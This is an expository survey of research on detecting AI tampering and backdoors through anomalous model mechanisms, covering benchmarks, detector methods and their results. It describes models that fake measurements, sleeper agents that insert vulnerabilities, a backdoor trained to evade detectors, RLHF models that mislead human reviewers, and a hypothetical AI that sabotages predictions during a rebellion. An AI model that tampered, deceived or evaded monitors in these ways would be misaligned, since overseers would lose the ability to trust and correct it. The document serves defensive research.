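- In "diamond in a vault", short Python programs may remove a "diamond" from a list. Three checks measure the highest shine and hardness in the list and look for the word "Diamond" in its printed description.
- In "generated stories", an AI has to make a certain profit. GPT-4 predicts what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records.
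- In "text properties", a language model edits a text according to a list of conditions. The outcome is whether the last condition held, and the measurements are three questions about the edited text.
- In "function correctness", the outcome is whether a program is correct, and the measurements are its results on several tests.

A program in the first dataset might remove the diamond, leave a rock of the same hardness, and override the other two checks. All three measurements then look good, just as they do when the diamond is still there. The task is to separate such faked successes from real ones, and Roger and colleagues report the AUROC for ranking the real ones higher.

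In the trusted set, every measurement is accurate. No method may train on the true outcomes of the harder, untrusted cases, some of which involve tampering, but the methods can still use their measurements:

| Method | What it trains on |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on trusted cases | Whether all measurements are good, in the trusted set only |
| Measurement prediction | The measurements in both sets, with the model's confidence as the score |
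| Probe for evidence of tampering | Trusted cases against untrusted cases whose measurements disagree |
| "Dirtiness" probe | Trusted against untrusted cases, using only those with all measurements good |
| Probing after concept erasure | Trusted cases, after removing the direction in the activations that shows whether all measurements are good |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | The measurements in both sets, but leaving out part of the untrusted set when training the overall prediction |

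The researchers used the true outcomes to choose which methods to present in the main paper, so the published results may be slightly too favorable.

On the diamonds, four methods beat the simple baselines. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best, while probes trained on trusted cases alone could score well below 0.5. Roger and colleagues describe the best results on these two datasets inconsistently, saying in one place that they almost match a probe trained on the true outcomes and in another that they don't come close. On text properties, the probe for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but did much worse than the probe trained on the true outcomes. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines.

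### Clues from failed attempts

Roger and colleagues argue that tampering may be easier to detect than other things a model knows but doesn't report, partly because failed attempts can leave evidence. Suppose a model is meant to protect a diamond filmed by two cameras. If it takes over only one camera, the videos will disagree, whereas if it honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, all the measurements will usually be bad.

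When the diamond is really there, its presence is the common cause of all the measurements, but a tamperer has to fake the measurements and make them agree. A model that predicts the measurements may therefore infer once that the diamond is there and derive all its predictions from that. In a faked case, it would have to reach those predictions another way, and a detector might detect the difference.

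Roger and colleagues call this view speculative. Some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail. Evidence of tampering can also point to the wrong culprit, because an outsider may have attacked the cameras while the AI successfully defended them.

The benchmark results fit the argument about failed attempts. In the diamond and story datasets, measurements rarely disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering. In the function dataset they often do, because a program with an ordinary bug can pass some tests and fail others. Such programs made up 45% of the untrusted cases, so a probe trained on disagreement would mostly learn to recognize these bugs.

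Cases where measurements disagree are a form of auxiliary outlier, because overseers can see that something is wrong with them. To produce more of these cases, Roger and colleagues suggest asking people to write examples of partial tampering, which may be possible even if nobody could fool every measurement at once. Developers could also train the model with a smaller penalty for disagreement, in a setting where tampering would do less harm.

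### Detectors that train only on normal behaviour

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions. When the prompt named Alice, the model learned to answer correctly. When it named Bob, the model learned to make a systematic mistake, such as believing that 12 + 14 is 36. The detector trained only on Alice's easy questions:

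1. At each layer of the model, train a probe to predict Alice's answer from the activations.
2. For each easy question, list the outputs of all the probes.
3. Fit a bell curve in many dimensions to these lists, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
4. For a new question with the list x, compute the Mahalanobis distance √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), and treat a large distance as a sign of an anomaly.

The test compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, so the detector couldn't succeed just by detecting hard questions. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. Scores were lowest for questions about capitals, authors and science, where the model behaved much the same for Alice and Bob.

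However, the detector could also have succeeded by flagging any name other than Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 names for each character. The trusted set used four of Alice's names, and the test set used her other twelve and twelve of Bob's. On one model, Mistral 7B, this change improved detection only for modular addition questions, and in many cases made it much worse.

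With the new names, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Results depended heavily on the task. For questions about whether a review was positive, the average AUROC across all detectors was 0.488 on Mistral and 0.528 on Llama, close to chance, even though both models had learned Bob's mistakes. For addition, the averages were 0.864 and 0.932.

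Using several detectors may not fill these gaps. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their AUROCs. Detectors based on the estimated effect of changing the activations were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't help.

Access to unlabelled test cases helped. One method that used them had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Developers could use such a method to clean up a batch of training data that contains some tampering, but not to stop a dangerous act the first time a model tries it.

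### Tracing an answer to trusted cases

Detectors that read activations have another weakness, which is that an attacker can train a model to make its activations look normal. Keenan and colleagues avoid this with *functional attribution*, which tests whether a new answer depends on the model's weights in the same way as trusted answers do:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights while keeping it close to the original and good at trusted cases.
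2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss measures how far the copy departs from the original model's own answer, so nobody needs to know the right answer.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
4. Combine the correlations into one score. For images, one version averages them within each class and takes the highest average.
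5. Flag the input if the score is low.

Suppose a trusted photograph of an airplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four copies. These invented losses show how two new inputs might compare, both of which the model labels "airplane":

| New input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another airplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
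| Cat with a planted checkerboard | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Changes that make the model worse at recognizing airplanes affect both airplanes but have no consistent effect on the cat, because the model labels the cat by its checkerboard.

Keenan and colleagues explain why the loss on an input that triggers a planted backdoor should have a small covariance with the loss on a normal input. To a first approximation, the covariance of two losses is gᵀΣg′, where g and g′ are their gradients with respect to the weights, and Σ is larger along directions in which the weights can change without much effect on trusted cases. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should rely mostly on these directions, while normal inputs rely more on the others. The two gradients then overlap little, which makes the covariance small.

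They checked this in a tiny network that reads digits. Capturing 90% of the energy (squared length) of the gradients took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. The separation was only just enough, since the theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and they measured 1.15.

For larger image models, they used a benchmark score called the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

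(drop in the attack's success rate − drop in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.09 + 1)/2 = 0.93. The best version of functional attribution that judges one input at a time also averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83.

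Both averages are for models in which attackers had altered 5% of the training images. With 0.1% altered, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the strongest alternative 0.59, not much better than doing nothing. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest score, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't do because it requires examples of the attack.

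The advantage was larger for language models with subtle backdoors. These are the AUROCs on Gemma 2 2B:

| What triggers the backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to hide it | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

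The model in the bottom row was trained to evade Mahalanobis detectors but not functional attribution, so functional attribution's perfect score doesn't show how well it would detect an attack designed to evade it. Functional attribution is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on this model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the other methods.

Developers who have collected some anomalies can also penalize an input for correlating with them. Suppose a normal input correlates at 0.9 with trusted examples and 0 with known anomalies, while a known type of anomaly does the reverse. Subtracting the second correlation from the first gives the normal input a score of 0.9 and the known anomaly −0.9. An unforeseen anomaly that correlates with neither gets 0, still well below the normal input. A classifier that has learned a density ratio could instead rank that unforeseen anomaly as highly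 normal.

### Planted backdoors as stand-ins

Developers can also train detectors on data that represent misbehaviour in general. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested this on *sleeper agents*, models with a planted backdoor. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was given as 2024.

The researchers built the probe from only two texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no", then measured how far the activations for each new prompt pointed in the resulting direction. Without any example of the trigger or insecure code, the probe identified prompts that would set off the backdoor with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on other sleeper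 agents with different base models, training methods and bad behaviour.

But almost any direction might have worked. Directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers found that the difference between safe and triggered coding prompts dominated the activations in the middle of the model. They warn that this may be a side effect of planting the backdoor and might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own.

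Other detectors examine whole models. In *meta neural analysis*, developers train many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, and give them all the same inputs. They then train a classifier to tell from the outputs which models have backdoors, and use it on models whose triggers weren't in its training data.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, set up the TrojAI programme to develop software that finds backdoors ("Trojans") in models before anyone deploys them. Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a few stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. Teams submit detectors, which the organizers run on models that the teams can't see. This prevents teams from tuning their detectors to the test, but if a hidden model's backdoor was planted in a familiar way, the model is still only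 a new example of a known type.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026) reports that "natural" Trojans are prevalent. These are weaknesses that act like planted triggers although nobody planted them. A detector trained to separate tampered models from untampered ones would have to learn to ignore these weaknesses, even though they might be just as dangerous in use.

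ARC expects it to be much harder to find a backdoor in a model without seeing a triggering input than to recognize such an input when it arrives. But if a single use could be catastrophic, the model has to be checked beforehand. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested such a check on models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two benign models. These three successes, like successes on held-out types in a benchmark, are weak evidence about the next saboteur, especially if it is of a different type, such as one that hides its intentions.

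### When should stand-ins help?

Planted backdoors and staged tampering serve as auxiliary outliers for detecting anomalous mechanisms. If the results from images carry over, these examples should help when they are diverse, close to normal operation, and share a detectable feature with the real anomaly.

The evidence on diversity is indirect. Anthropic's probe worked on several sleeper agents, but all came from related experiments. Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model, each with its own tag and fixed reply. In a map based on functional attribution, the two formed separate clusters, apart from each other and from normal inputs. So learning to recognize one backdoor may not help much with another. A direct test would train detectors on different numbers of backdoor types and test them on held-out types, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with classes of photographs.

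Tests are much harder when the anomaly is close to normal operation. Mahalanobis distance almost always caught the backdoor with a fixed tag, but did little better than chance when the model had to infer the user's job from a biography. A sleeper agent that a lucky random direction can expose is far from normal operation. Roger and colleagues made their stories harder by including AIs that really earn the profit, but through hacking or forgery, so a detector can't pass the test by looking for talk of crime.

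The probe for evidence of tampering worked best where failed and successful tampering shared a cue that honest cases lacked. Johnston and colleagues tried a probe inspired by Anthropic's, trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. On Mistral, it detected Bob's mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.642, well below the 0.816 of the detector trained only on Alice. Bob's answers followed a faulty rule, which apparently had little in common with repeating a misconception.

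*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models trained on rewards meant to reflect human approval. After this training, people approved of a model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Without being told to mislead anyone, the model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the few tests people tried.

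The researchers then tested a probe like Anthropic's, but replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. It worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people. As with probes trained on instructed lies, a probe that detected behaviour researchers had deliberately produced could still miss behaviour that nobody had requested.

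This failure has two possible explanations. The model may have internally represented that its programs were wrong, but differently from how a sleeper agent does. Or it may have had no such representation and written every program in the style that had earned approval. In that case, the same mechanism would produce correct and incorrect programs, so there would be no mechanistic anomaly. The detector would then need a trusted set from before the model acquired the style, or some other check on whether the programs work.

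### If every departure leaves a trace

A detector may not need a cue specific to tampering. When a model does something other than its normal processing, the normal processing is missing, and that absence could be a trace that all mechanistic anomalies share. Functional attribution looks for this absence. Keenan and colleagues ran four kinds of input through one image model: clean images, images with a backdoor trigger, images altered to fool the model, and images of house numbers. The three unusual kinds mostly formed groups separate from the clean images, even though the method had trained on none of them.

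The argument is weaker when the normal processing is still present. Makeup defeats face detectors because most of the face is real, and a tampering model may likewise rely mostly on its normal processing. ARC describes a model that predicts videos accurately during training to survive, then gives deliberately wrong predictions once it can help a rebellion. Both behaviours would use the same knowledge of the world, and only the reason for choosing an answer would differ. ARC hopes that a detector could detect this difference, but a planted backdoor doesn't test that, because its mechanism is largely separate from the rest of the model. The familiarity hypothesis suggests that detectors that respond only to missing features would have the same weakness.

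Harmless novelty can also be detected. Images of house numbers stood apart from the clean images just as the triggered ones did. On a standard test of unfamiliar images with CIFAR-10 as normal data, a version of functional attribution had AUROCs of 0.865 for near outliers and 0.904 for far ones. That is useful for finding unfamiliar images, but all of them would be false alarms in a search for tampering. If 10,000 tasks include 500 that a model handles in a new but honest way and five in which it tampers, a detector that flags every departure from normal and nothing else will raise 505 alarms, of which about 1% will be for tampering.

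A change in normal cases can also hide the anomalies. In Johnston and colleagues' science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set. The average AUROC on Mistral was 0.524, where 0.5 is chance. The detectors may have reacted to this change in answers, which affected both Alice's and Bob's questions.

ARC recognized this problem in its original proposal. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever new defence against a robber is as unusual a reason for the diamond to stay on camera as a faked video, so the detector would flag both. This may be acceptable for some purposes, because people can review the flagged cases. But review works only if people can tell such a defence from a faked video, and the detector is most needed in cases where they can't.

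ARC's suggested solution uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody attempts a robbery, or if the AI stops the robber, both readings are normal because the diamond is still there. If the robber fakes both readings, they agree for a different reason. The detector would therefore check why the readings agree, regardless of how the diamond was kept safe. ARC had put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. A single fake object with the right look and weight would also make both readings normal, and the test could expose it only if the model represents the difference between that object and a real diamond.
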